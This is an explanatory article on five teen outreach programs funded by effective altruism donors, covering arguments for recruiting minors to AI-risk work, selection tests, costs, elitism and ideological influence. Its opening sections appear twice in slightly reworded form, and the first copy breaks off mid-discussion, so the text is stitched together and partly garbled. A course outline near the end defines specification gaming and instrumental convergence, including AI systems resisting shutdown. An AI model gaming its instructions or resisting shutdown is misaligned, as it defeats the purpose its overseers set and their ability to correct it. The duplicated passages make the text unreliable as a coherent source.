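# Leaf and other teen outreach programs, and the debate over recruiting minors to AI risk

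## The five programs and why they seek out teenagers

Leaf is a nonprofit that began in Britain and runs selective five-week online courses for students aged 15 to 19. Each course covers a school subject or a problem (mathematics, biology, history, the dangers of artificial intelligence) and how a talented student might use it to do good. On the home page, *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* (2026), the organizers describe their aim as preparing teenagers "to have a positive impact at university and with their career". Four other programs have sought similar teenagers. Non-Trivial runs online research fellowships. The Atlas Fellowship brought high school students to California until it closed in 2023. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is an American camp for students gifted in mathematics, and ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, grew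 out of it. All five have taken money from funders in the effective altruism movement, some of whom hoped the students would go on to work on the risks of advanced AI. People inside and outside the movement disagree about whether anyone should recruit minors to that cause.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its early supporters compared global health charities. Many later turned to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they count advanced AI as one possible source. These risks seem more urgent under longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This concern led the movement to AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A large share of the money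 for these efforts has come from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) explains a grant to SPARC partly by the hope that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

### The case for starting before university

The main argument for recruiting teenagers is that they will soon make choices that limit their later options. A British pupil picks three or four subjects at 16 and a degree course a year or two later. Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf from 2022, wrote in Leaf's 2024 review of its pilots that such choices already affect how much good a person will do, and that schools mostly reward clever teenagers for getting into university. Harris lowered the minimum age from 16 to 15 after realising that pupils about to choose their A-levels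 might benefit too. The team at Non-Trivial likewise wants to reach people before "option-constraining decisions, like what to study at university".

If this is right, a small nudge at 17 can matter for decades, because someone who starts with computer science instead of medicine never has to retrain. But a program should get credit only for its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A student who would have come across AI safety at 20 anyway gains three years by hearing of it at 17, which is worth something but much less than a whole career.

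Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) had already tried the idea in ordinary schools, with poor results. Its staff first supported university students who helped pupils set up clubs, then looked for pupils and teachers to run sessions themselves, and from early 2018 sent in their own instructors. In 2019, after SHIC had suspended its school work, Catherine Low, who managed SHIC, compiled the experience of several such projects. Pupils understood the ideas and few objected, but very few acted on them afterwards. Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within the movement, added up the outcomes of all these projects. More than five years of full-time-equivalent work had led three students to join university groups or change career plans, and another 10 to 20 to eat less meat or start fundraisers. It had raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities. Mayer thought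 a university group would do better.

Baxter Bullock, a co-founder of SHIC, drew a different lesson from the same record. Bullock thought the team stopped because it could not see its impact. Perhaps no short-term measure could have shown it, in Bullock's view, since the effect would appear later, when a former pupil chose a degree or decided what to do with an inheritance. That is a fair point, but as Bullock acknowledged, it leaves organizers with little evidence to guide them. One of the clearest successes in Low's compilation involved a medical student rather than a schoolchild. Volunteers on an Australian charity relay spoke mostly to high school audiences, but they met the student, Peter McIntyre, at a conference and drew McIntyre further into the movement. McIntyre later founded Non-Trivial.

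Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) that people had concluded too much from these failures. He thought a few hours of talks to an unselected audience would achieve little with undergraduates either. The university groups he considered successful were at top universities, where they could choose among thousands of students and keep the chosen ones engaged for months. Shlegeris wanted the same approach for teenagers, and named SPARC and ESPR as the nearest examples. Low had also suggested that a longer fellowship with a strong brand might attract "highly promising students". Organizers now call the approach talent search, meaning finding unusually able young people early and supporting them.

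Shlegeris also gave reasons why teenagers might be a better audience than students. They have more free time, and fewer people compete for it. They might also be easier to persuade, because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". When Shlegeris asked people at a workshop for newer longtermists who had heard of EA before 18, about two thirds raised their hands.

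Shlegeris weighed this against the delay before a teenager can do useful work. If each year of delay reduces a recruit's value by 10%, a recruit four years younger than a first-year undergraduate is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. Recruiting teenagers would then need to cost about a third less to break even, which Shlegeris found plausible. Most of Leaf's early participants were 16 or 17, so for Leaf the gap is nearer two years and the loss about a fifth. But the result depends heavily on the rate. At 25% a year, the four-year gap leaves only 32% of the value, and anyone who expects decisive developments in AI within a few years should presumably use a rate at least that high. Shlegeris listed other dangers more briefly, including isolation, narrower intellectual interests and abuse. A commenter thought abuse deserved far more space, given an earlier failure at ESPR in safeguarding, the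 British term for protecting children and young people from abuse, neglect and other harm.

Peter Hurford, who had thought about SHIC's problems at some length, raised the objection I find hardest to answer with the available data.

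## The five programs and why they seek out teenagers

Leaf is a nonprofit organization that began in Britain and runs selective online courses for students aged 15 to 19. Each five-week course covers how a talented student might use a school subject or a problem (mathematics, biology, history, the dangers of artificial intelligence) to do good. The home page, *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* (2026), describes the aim as preparing teenagers "to have a positive impact at university and with their career". Four other programs have sought similar students. Non-Trivial runs online research fellowships. The Atlas Fellowship brought high school students to California until it closed in 2023. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is an American camp for students gifted in mathematics, and ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, grew out of it. All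 five have taken money from funders in the effective altruism movement, some of whom hoped the students would go on to work on the risks of advanced AI. People inside and outside the movement disagree about whether anyone should recruit minors to that cause.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its early supporters compared global health charities. Many later turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they count advanced AI as one possible source. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, makes such risks seem more pressing. These concerns led to the movement's interest in AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the money has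 come from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. In *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), its staff explained a grant to SPARC partly by the hope that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

### The case for starting before university

The main argument for reaching people as teenagers is that they are still deciding what to study. A British pupil picks three or four A-level subjects at 16 and a degree course a year or two later. Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf from 2022, wrote in Leaf's 2024 review of its pilots that these choices already affect how much good a person will do, while schools mostly reward clever teenagers for getting into university. Harris lowered Leaf's minimum age from 16 to 15 after realising that pupils about to choose their A-levels might benefit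 too. The team at Non-Trivial also wants to reach people before "option-constraining decisions, like what to study at university".

If this is right, a small push at 17 can matter for decades, because someone who starts with computer science instead of medicine never has to retrain. But a program's effect is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A student who would have come across AI safety at 20 anyway gains three years by hearing of it at 17, which is worth something but much less than a whole career.

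Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) had already tried the idea in ordinary schools, with poor results. Its staff supported university students who helped pupils set up clubs, looked for pupils and teachers who would run sessions themselves, and from early 2018 relied on their own instructors. In 2019, after SHIC had suspended its school work, Catherine Low, who managed SHIC, compiled the experience of several such projects. Pupils understood the ideas and few objected to them, but very few acted on them afterwards. Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within the movement, added up the outcomes of all the projects. More than five years of full-time-equivalent work had led three students to join university groups or change career plans, led another 10 to 20 to eat less meat or start fundraisers, and raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities. Mayer thought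 this was poor compared with what a university group achieves.

Baxter Bullock, a co-founder of SHIC, interpreted the same record differently. Bullock thought the team stopped because it could not see its impact, and that perhaps no short-term measure could have shown it, since the effect would appear years later, when a former pupil chose a degree or decided what to do with an inheritance. This is a fair point, but as Bullock acknowledged, it leaves organizers with little evidence to guide them. One of the clearest successes in Low's compilation was a medical student, Peter McIntyre, rather than a school pupil. McIntyre became more involved in the movement after meeting volunteers from an Australian charity relay at a conference, though the relay spoke mostly to high school audiences, and later founded Non-Trivial.

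Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) that people had read too much into these failures. He thought a few hours of talks to an unselected audience would achieve little with undergraduates either. Many of the biggest EA groups were at top universities, where they could choose among thousands of students. Shlegeris wanted similar selection for teenagers, followed by weeks or months of contact, and named SPARC and ESPR as the nearest examples. Low had already suggested that a longer fellowship with a strong brand might attract "highly promising students". Organizers now call this approach talent search, meaning that they find unusually able young people early and support them.

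Shlegeris also gave reasons to think teenagers might be a better audience than undergraduates. They have more free time, and fewer people compete for it. They might also be easier to persuade, because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". At a workshop for newer longtermists, Shlegeris asked who had heard of EA before 18, and about two thirds raised their hands.

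Shlegeris also quantified a drawback, the delay before a teenager can do useful work. If each year of delay reduces a recruit's value by 10%, someone four years younger than a first-year undergraduate is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). Recruiting teenagers would then need to cost about a third less to break even, which Shlegeris found plausible. Most of Leaf's early participants were 16 or 17, so for Leaf the gap is nearer two years and the loss about a fifth. The result depends heavily on the rate, though. At 25% a year, the four-year gap leaves only 32% of the value, and anyone who expects decisive developments in AI within a few years should presumably use a rate at least that high. Shlegeris listed other dangers more briefly, including isolation, narrower intellectual interests and abuse. A commenter thought abuse deserved far more space, given an earlier failure at ESPR of safeguarding,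 the British term for protecting children and young people from harm.

Peter Hurford replied to Shlegeris that a high school recruit has four years of college in which to lose interest before starting any direct work. Hurford added that good students often want authority figures to like them, so they may endorse views enthusiastically but hold them weakly. An organizer who measures enthusiasm on the last day of a course would then overestimate the course's effect. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also worried that recruits would lose interest. He doubted the value of advising teenagers to study quantitative subjects, since they can already learn from other people that these subjects keep options open. Todd thought advice on which cause to work on was far more valuable, because some options may be over 100 times better than others and few people know it. He allowed that four extra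 years to think about causes could be useful.

The same discussion included figures from the movement's 2019 survey. Respondents who first got involved at 20 reported the highest engagement. Those who began at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who began at 21, and those who began at 17 were about as engaged as those who began at 22 or 23. Engagement was a little lower again among those who began at 15 or 16, with wide margins of error because so few people start that young. These figures are mildly reassuring, but only about the early starters who stayed. Someone who met the ideas at 16 and lost interest by 20 would rarely fill in the survey, and would probably not have attended Shlegeris's workshop either, so neither the survey nor the workshop figure is much evidence about the drift that worried Hurford.

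### The programs compared

The details below come mostly from the organizers' own pages, including ESPR's *FAQ*, SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth* and the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). SPARC's starting date is slightly uncertain because its organizers date it to 2012, but Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in 2016 that it had existed for three years.

| Program | First run | Organizer | Ages | Format and length | Main subject | Funders | Status in late 2026 |
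|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 2021 | Leaf Inc., under Jonah Boucher | 15–19 | Online; five weeks, about five hours a week | Using a school subject, or AI, to do good | EA Infrastructure Fund at first; now Carina Initiatives and parents | Active |
| Non-Trivial | 2022 | Peter McIntyre at first; now Leaf Inc. | 14–20 | Online; a foundations course in February and March, a fellowship from June to August | Students' own research on a world problem | Open Philanthropy, with an exit grant in 2025; now Carina | Active |
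| Atlas Fellowship | 2022 | Its own team | 13–19 | Residential; 11 days in the San Francisco Bay Area | Reasoning, AI and global problems | Open Philanthropy, Future Fund | Closed in November 2023 |
| ESPR | 2016, as EuroSPARC | FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague | 16–19 | Residential; 10 days in Somerset, England | Applied rationality and mathematics | Open Philanthropy earlier; now Carina | Active; 2026 camp set for 26 July to 5 August |
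| SPARC | 2012 | Its own nonprofit, under Yan Zhang | High school students | Residential; 10 or 11 days in California | Mathematics and applied rationality | Open Philanthropy, with an exit grant in 2024; quantitative trading firms | Active; 2026 camp set for 22 July to 1 August |

SPARC and ESPR are residential programs that last days or weeks. Both offer rationality training, which teaches habits for reasoning and deciding well. A student might estimate an unknown quantity, state how confident they are, and then find out how often such estimates are right. SPARC's home page lists causal modelling and cognitive science but doesn't mention EA or AI risk. But in a 2026 appeal for donations, the organizers said SPARC offered AI safety classes alongside topology, statistics and markets. The AI safety teachers had worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organizations that train newcomers to the field.

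AI risk was more prominent in SPARC's early plans. A 2015 grant proposal, quoted by Open Philanthropy, included teaching about careers with "AI safety research as a primary consideration". A former participant wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and EA, and that its focus had since widened. This account is second-hand but consistent with the proposal. Funders kept some of the original hope. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) describes a $700,000 grant made in the belief that SPARC could encourage students to pursue ideas related to EA and longtermism.

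ESPR focuses more on general reasoning. Its curriculum covers game theory, cryptography and argumentation, as well as AI evaluation, and FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* directs students particularly interested in AI to PAIR, a separate camp. A former ESPR student who joined the 2020 discussion recalled that EA "wasn't strongly emphasised". Leaf and Non-Trivial focus on the question of how to do good. Atlas fell between these approaches, teaching careful reasoning and then applying it to poverty, existential risks and, especially in 2023, AI.

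### Atlas closes and the money changes

Atlas was by far the most expensive of these programs. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had each given it $5 million by July 2022, according to its EA Forum entry. The Future Fund collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose wealth had financed it. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December and $2 million in April 2023, for work it classed as building a community to reduce global catastrophic risks.

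In a November 2023 letter, co-founder Jonas Vollmer told students and parents that there would be no further programs, and gave three reasons. First, Vollmer had wanted to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders no longer seemed likely to pay for that. Second, the program had helped able students take on ambitious projects, but less than Vollmer had hoped. Third, AI was advancing rapidly, and Vollmer and other staff expected to do more good by working on its safety directly. The third reason is a form of Shlegeris's discount rate, since people with good reason to believe in teenage talent decided that safety work was too urgent to wait for it.

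The other programs soon lost their main funder as well. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced in June 2024 that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, saying this did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. Non-Trivial's team reported that high school programs were among those sub-causes. SPARC received a final $180,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024), and Non-Trivial received a final $916,374, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025). Non-Trivial's contact at Open Philanthropy still thought the program was cost-effective enough to fund.

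Carina Initiatives has since become the main funder of Leaf, Non-Trivial and ESPR. Carina says it aims to create a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, and its summary of that purpose doesn't mention EA or AI risk. SPARC relies on trading firms, though its organizers would like other donors too. The programs therefore depend less than they once did on a funder that wanted recruits for work on catastrophic risks, though this doesn't show whether their teaching has changed.

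### How Leaf got here

Leaf's first program was a residential pilot in 2021. The team wrote to about 200 schools and accepted 16 students, all of whom came. Harris took over from Alex Holness-Tofts in 2022 and ran a slightly larger version. Participants seemed to change their minds about which problems mattered most, but their longer-term engagement disappointed Harris. Leaf ran a third residential program in 2023, and Harris compared accepted applicants with those who had narrowly missed a place. After three months, the differences between the two groups seemed too small to justify the expense, and Harris shelved residential programs indefinitely.

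By then Harris was applying for other jobs, but online courses saved the project. They were cheap, and in early 2024 they drew ten times as many applications as the previous online course, helped by a former student's TikTok video that got 100,000 views. Leaf was still short of money. In its appeal for 2025, Jonah Boucher, the next managing director, warned that its future was uncertain without new donors.

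Carina's support came that year. Leaf also became a tax-exempt nonprofit in the United States and made plans to recruit there. The first international cohort ran from 19 January to 1 March 2026. Leaf and Non-Trivial's announcement, *Do you know exceptional high school students?*, still treated a merger of the two programs as one possibility. By autumn, Non-Trivial had come under Leaf Inc.'s legal umbrella. Boucher was in charge, Harris and McIntyre were among the advisers, and the programs remained separate. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported 684 Leaf finalists and 125 Non-Trivial fellows so far that year. Leaf currently uses "finalist" to mean an applicant accepted into the selective cohort with live discussions. The two programs had secured several years of funding and planned to take 1,600 students through their main programs in the next twelve months.

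## How the programs choose teenagers, and the charge of elitism

These programs advertise openly for high achievers. Leaf (2026) invites "top 15–19-year-olds" in a flyer that an English school posted on its website. The flyer quotes praise from four students and lists an olympiad or competition result beside each quotation. Non-Trivial formed partnerships in 2024 with competitions in mathematics, programming, science and debating. FABRIC advertises ESPR to "mathematically talented students" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Atlas offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted. A reader of the launch post objected that this would encourage inflated praise, and the Atlas Fellowship team replied that nominations only helped publicize the program and did not affect admission. These channels probably matter as much as the tests that follow, because a program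 can only choose among the teenagers who hear of it.

### From application to acceptance

Applicants to Leaf spend about 30 minutes on a form and then take a puzzle and personality assessment, according to *Leaf Summer 2026*, a notice on an EA opportunities board. Staff use the puzzles and some written questions about impact to look for "talent, agency, altruism, and honesty/integrity".

For winter 2026, 3,901 teenagers from more than 90 countries applied to Leaf. It accepted 11.2% of them, or about 437. Of those, 368 enrolled and 320 earned a certificate, which took at least 25 hours of work. The share of accepted students who enrolled fell from 92% in the previous cohort, when Leaf admitted only students based in the UK, to 84% in this first international cohort, and staff blamed time zones. For the summer, Leaf accepted 13.5% of 3,580 applicants.

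Non-Trivial relies more on puzzles. Borderless' student listing, *Research Scholars Program*, describes 25 minutes of brainteasers, 20 minutes of further puzzles, and no requirement for previous experience. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported that 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9%) got into the 2026 foundations course and 417 finished it. The smaller summer fellowship accepted 137 students from 26 countries.

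Leaf invites everyone it rejects to take a free online course on their own. In winter 2026, 657 of these "Independent Learners" finished one, about a fifth as many as Leaf had rejected. They get the reading and exercises but not the live discussions. Leaf also referred 43 of its winter graduates to Non-Trivial's foundations course. Non-Trivial had previously rejected 23 of them, but accepted them after they did well at Leaf. Those 23 are a tiny share of the thousands Non-Trivial rejects, but their acceptance suggests that five weeks of observed work can reveal ability that an application misses.

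The residential camps have about 30 places each and spend longer on each candidate. FABRIC's *Application process 2026* describes a form with a task and open-ended questions, which should take no more than two hours. Some applicants then get about two more hours of tasks, and the successful ones have an online interview. Applicants may use language models if they say which one and how, though the organizers doubt that a model will give interesting answers. SPARC asks for a written application and sometimes a short interview. It requires no grades, test scores or references, according to Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*, but invites applicants to list awards and projects. Even without those requirements, it attracts unusually accomplished students, and three members of one recent cohort had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

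Atlas selected students through a preliminary form, a written stage of two to five hours, and one or two video interviews. On its website, the Atlas Fellowship (2023) listed olympiad medals and an SAT score of at least 1500 as signs of ability. It also told students from "nontraditional" backgrounds to ignore the list and try the problems.

### What the puzzle scores show

In one fairly typical Atlas problem, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has a certain gene, Aisha and Darius lack it, and nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Is anyone with the gene analyzing someone without it? The answer is yes, though many people say there is too little information. If Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, who lacks it, and if she lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analyzing her. The problem needs no advanced mathematics, which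 is why such tests appeal to organizers who want to find talent outside the best schools.

Leaf and Non-Trivial report their scores as percentiles normed on adults. Leaf's winter 2026 finalists averaged the 91st percentile, and a student at that level did better than 91% of the adults on whom the developers tried the test. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an IQ of about 120. The median student Non-Trivial accepted in 2026 scored just below the 99.9th percentile, which would be an IQ of about 146. Only one adult in a thousand scores above the 99.9th percentile, so the exact figure depends on very few people in the comparison group.

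The percentile doesn't measure how a student ranks among other 17-year-olds. Someone who is studying mathematics at school may have practised this kind of reasoning more recently than most adults, which would inflate their percentile. The average among accepted students is also high partly because the organizers used the score to choose them. It is good evidence that the selection was strict, but not that high scorers gain more from a course than others would or will do more good afterwards.

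Leaf's figures are hard to compare across years. Boucher's *Leaf Courses* put the median Fellow of summer 2024 at the 95th percentile, when Fellows were about the top 7% of applicants. The 2026 figure is an average, which a few low scores can pull down, and it covers a broader group. So the lower number doesn't necessarily mean the applicants were weaker.

Objections to the tests began with Non-Trivial's first quiz. A reader of McIntyre's announcement, *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, pointed out that synonym questions are much easier for native English speakers, though the program was recruiting across Europe. The reader also disliked that the quiz showed applicants their results, because this would encourage them to train for the test and guess at cutoffs, and might leave some feeling inadequate after what was "essentially an IQ test". Cheating is also a problem. In 2026 Non-Trivial excluded applicants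 whose dishonesty it had verified for the first time, and the median score still rose.

### The Atlas scholarships

The angriest argument about selection was over money. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship offered about 100 students a $50,000 scholarship each, plus an all-expenses-paid summer program. A co-founder said the money was for educational purposes only. Readers replied that the program's rules let students take a lump sum at 18, and that the permitted uses included travel, technology and support during unpaid internships.

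After Open Philanthropy made its second grant to Atlas in December 2022, a former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected argued on the EA Forum against the scholarships. The critic put the total prize money at $6.74 million, including smaller awards for Indian fellows and finalists and a $1 million project fund. With teaching, travel and the venue included, they estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. They calculated that the same sum would save more than 20 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

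Tax returns support the estimate fairly well. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* (2026), a page in a database of American nonprofits, shows expenses of $8.1 million in one year, including $6.1 million in grants. Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* dates the same total to 2022. Atlas hosted 106 students that year, so the cost was about $77,000 per student, or about $19,000 without the grants. The first figure is a little too high, because some of the grants went to finalists who did not attend. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship* gives only $3.5 million for 2022, apparently from an earlier return that left out most of the scholarships.

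The critic also argued that SPARC and ESPR already attracted excellent students without paying them, and that a scholarship half the size might have attracted 80% to 90% of the same applicants. Friends among the fellows had told the critic that many fellows came from families who could easily pay for college. Recruiting through olympiads also seemed odd to the critic if "talent search" meant finding people whom others overlook.

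Several people replied that the scholarship was valuable because it wasn't tied to tuition. One researcher recalled selling software and teaching mathematics to pay for living expenses, and thought $50,000 would have freed up a lot of time for early research. One fellow was considering a year of possibly unpaid work abroad, which their well-off parents probably wouldn't have paid for. Another had a place at Cambridge but might have to decline it, and expected that attending a top university would leave them about $150,000 in debt even with the Atlas money.

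Others defended the scholarship as a bet on a few exceptional careers. If one person in the top 1% for potential impact will achieve more than ten people in the top 5%, an extra $45,000 to attract that person is cheap. On this view, the wealth of some fellows is a reason to offer more, because rich students need a larger incentive to apply. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that the organizers can recognize such people at 17 and that the money brings in people who wouldn't have come for a free camp. Nobody in the discussion had evidence on the second point. The critic's figure of 80% to 90% was a guess, and so were the defenders' assumptions. Vollmer later admitted that Atlas had helped its students less than hoped, which is some evidence against the bet, though the largest benefits would take longer than two years to appear.

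A fellow answered the complaint about privilege with a poll Vollmer had conducted. Of 50 to 60 respondents, 7 said their parents were paying for everything and 9 already had a full scholarship. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less, and 23 said they could attend a better college if money were no concern. The critic objected that people have a reason to say yes if there is even a small chance it will get them more money. The fellow didn't think this was enough to make anyone lie, and added an informal count of 12 acquaintances who couldn't easily afford college and 5 who could. A simpler problem is the wording, since a student from a comfortable family could truthfully say that a full scholarship would mean fewer loans. The poll makes it unlikely that nearly all the fellows were rich, but it can't establish how many were.

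The malaria comparison seems less useful than it looks, because Open Philanthropy classed its grants as work on catastrophic risks and the money would probably not have gone to bed nets. The comparison is apt for someone who thinks the whole category deserves less money, but it then applies equally to everything else in the category. The comparison with SPARC is a stronger criticism of Atlas, because SPARC had a similar purpose and sought similar students. The critic also asked about a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the grant investigator had followed its disclosure policy and had approval to continue.

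The Atlas Fellowship cut its scholarship to $10,000 for 2023. It had lost one of its two main funders by then, so the criticism may not have been the reason.

### What a place costs

The table shows each program's stated costs divided by the number of students who took part or finished. ESPR is missing because its pages give no total.

| Program | Stated cost | Divided by | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
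| Leaf, early 2024 | About £30,000 | Completed Fellows | About £250 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | About $35,000 | 320 certificates | About $110 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | About $300,000 | 542 completions | About $550 |
| SPARC, typical year | $100,000–150,000 | About 30 students | $3,300–5,000 |
| Atlas, 2022 | $8.1 million | 106 students | About $77,000 |
| Atlas, 2023 | $4.5 million | 88 students | About $51,000 |

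The £250 comes from Harris's 2024 review, which also gave £40 per completion at any level, including self-study. The winter 2026 figure is Leaf's $45,000 of tuition minus its reported surplus of about $10,000. It covers only the direct costs of running the cohort, not curriculum development, insurance or the rest of the organization's budget. Non-Trivial's total covers two programs, the foundations course and the fellowship, and anyone who finished both is counted twice among the 542. SPARC's range comes from its appeal for donations, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*.

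The Atlas figures include scholarships, which the students keep, so they overstate the cost of teaching. But Atlas was still expensive with the smaller scholarship. Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, which reproduces the 2023 return, shows $1.1 million spent on premises alone. Excluding grants, the cost per student roughly doubled to $39,000, although Atlas recovered some of this by renting out property.

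The students also get very different things for the money. A Leaf certificate represents about 25 hours of work at home, while SPARC provides 10 or 11 days of classes, meals and company. A camp that costs 40 times as much per student might be worth it if it changes lives far more often, but the table doesn't show whether it does. Still, the cost differences are too large to be explained by the accounting problems. SPARC could have hosted at least 15 students for what one Atlas student cost in 2022, so the Atlas organizers would have needed good reasons to expect 15 times the benefit.

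### Who gets in

Leaf answers the charge of elitism by saying that it awards places based on ability, not money. Families choose between free, subsidised, standard and supporter tiers, and Leaf gives free access to everyone who asks for it. In winter 2026, 42% of families took the free tier, up 15 percentage points. The others paid about $210 on average. The camps and Non-Trivial charge nothing. ESPR also offers travel scholarships, and Non-Trivial gave each of its 2024 fellows $500, according to its *Summer program for high schoolers*.

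This is a good answer to the worry that fees keep poor students out after Leaf has accepted them, but it is much weaker evidence about who applies and who passes. Because Leaf doesn't make families prove need, the 42% is the share who preferred not to pay, and some of them could presumably have afforded the fee. Applicants also need fluent English, a free afternoon or evening for the live sessions, and a teacher, parent or friend who has heard of Leaf.

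The programs' alumni outcomes resemble those of an elite school. More than half of the Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni who reported a university attend an Ivy League institution or one of the global top ten. Such figures are uncertain, and in Non-Trivial's 2024 data they vary widely between small groups. Among students with a university place, 67% of 48 fellows from 2023 had one at these institutions, as did 43% of 37 fellows from 2024 and 20% of 20 finalists who had missed a fellowship. Students with impressive offers may also be more willing to report them. Even so, the 61 fellows who gave SAT scores in 2024 averaged 1558, slightly above the Harvard average Non-Trivial quotes.

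None of this proves that the students are rich. A program could produce the same university list by choosing brilliant teenagers from poor families and helping them with applications, or by choosing professionals' children who were going to Harvard anyway. Leaf's best evidence of reaching new people is that half of its winter finalists had no contact with effective altruism or several related sources in the previous three months, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on them. But those figures don't show whether the students are privileged, since an olympiad medallist at an expensive school can also be new to effective altruism.

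Telling these possibilities apart would require data on family income, parents' education and type of school, for both applicants and those accepted. The organizers' public summaries include none of this, but they do cover gender and ethnicity. About half of Leaf's 2024 Fellows were female, and about two thirds chose an ethnicity other than white. At Non-Trivial that year, about 46% of fellows were female, non-binary or other, and about 14% chose an ethnicity other than Asian or white. These figures are only a partial answer to the charge, because a student from any of these groups may attend a private school.

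British universities already collect the missing information. The University of Leeds' access scheme, *Leeds Futures*, accepts free school meals or a household income of £25,000 or less as evidence of eligibility. With two similar questions on its form, Leaf could tell whether poorer students rarely apply or apply and fail. The first would call for different advertising, and the second would be a reason to look again at the puzzles.

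## What the programs teach, and the charge of ideological influence

Leaf's "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI" is the course most relevant to the dispute over AI risk. The free, self-paced online version has 59 lessons and 6.5 hours of video. Four lessons are introductory, and the rest fall into five parts.

| Part | Lessons | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | What AI and neural networks are, what drives progress, what pioneers of the field think |
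| 2 | 10 | Specification gaming, instrumental convergence, bias, AI ethics, deepfakes |
| 3 | 11 | Whether AI could cause extinction, where experts stand, common objections, AI-enhanced dystopia |
| 4 | 10 | Technical safety research, careers, competitions |
| 5 | 12 | Regulation, the debate over pausing AI, degrees and careers that don't require coding |

Specification gaming happens when an AI system satisfies the wording of its instructions but fails to achieve their purpose. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

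Three of the lessons are about the harms of current systems, and nine are about what the student could do about AI risks, including which degree to choose. Students meet some disagreement, for example over how likely extinction is and whether people could just unplug a dangerous system. But no lesson is devoted to the argument that the extinction risk is exaggerated or distracts from present harms, and the pause debate is mostly about how to respond to the danger. Lesson titles are limited evidence of balance, since a good lesson on expert opinion could give sceptics a fair hearing, and a course on the dangers of AI should presumably spend most of its time on dangers. Still, a student could finish the course knowing much more about how to choose between technical and policy work than about why someone might choose neither.

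The students' ratings don't help here. According to Leaf's review of its pilots, Fellows in early 2024 rated its courses an average of 9.0 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend, although Harris had put far less effort into the AI curriculum than into the others.

### How the other programs differ

Non-Trivial's first course, *How to (actually) change the world*, taught effective altruism fairly directly. The announcement described it as an introduction to "foundational ideas in EA", such as choosing a career for its impact and weighing each possible outcome by its probability. A high school student praised it for "subtly teaching EA principles". Another reader complained that a quiz had marked an answer wrong when the question had no clear right answer. A third suggested asking students to imagine being among the first people to work on cancer or climate change, because a listener would then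 be "more welcoming to hear a new strange problem". The team liked this and said it would use something similar.

The fellowship that followed is built around students' own research. Non-Trivial's 2024 review lists seven projects, none of them about the risks of AI, including a forecast for dengue, a way to detect plant diseases and a psychological scale. The organizers picked these examples for a funding appeal, so they may not be typical. The year before, a team working on information security at AI companies won both the main prize and a separate prize for AI governance.

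Even when students choose their own topic, worksheets, mentors and judges can favour some choices over others. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street Magazine*, quotes a former fellow, Samuel Ratnam, who felt that the worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology". Ratnam, who now does AI alignment research, later returned as a facilitator and recalled trying to persuade others about AI safety.

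Non-Trivial's staff had worried about this themselves. In 2024 they reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, particularly about ideas associated with effective altruism (EA). They then rewrote the worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of EA, held events on that criticism, and changed the prize rubric so it no longer favoured particular causes. For 2025 they made students' agreement with "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research" a main measure of success. These sensible changes suggest that the earlier materials did push students to some extent. The magazine doesn't give the date of Ratnam's fellowship, so his complaint may be about the old worksheets.

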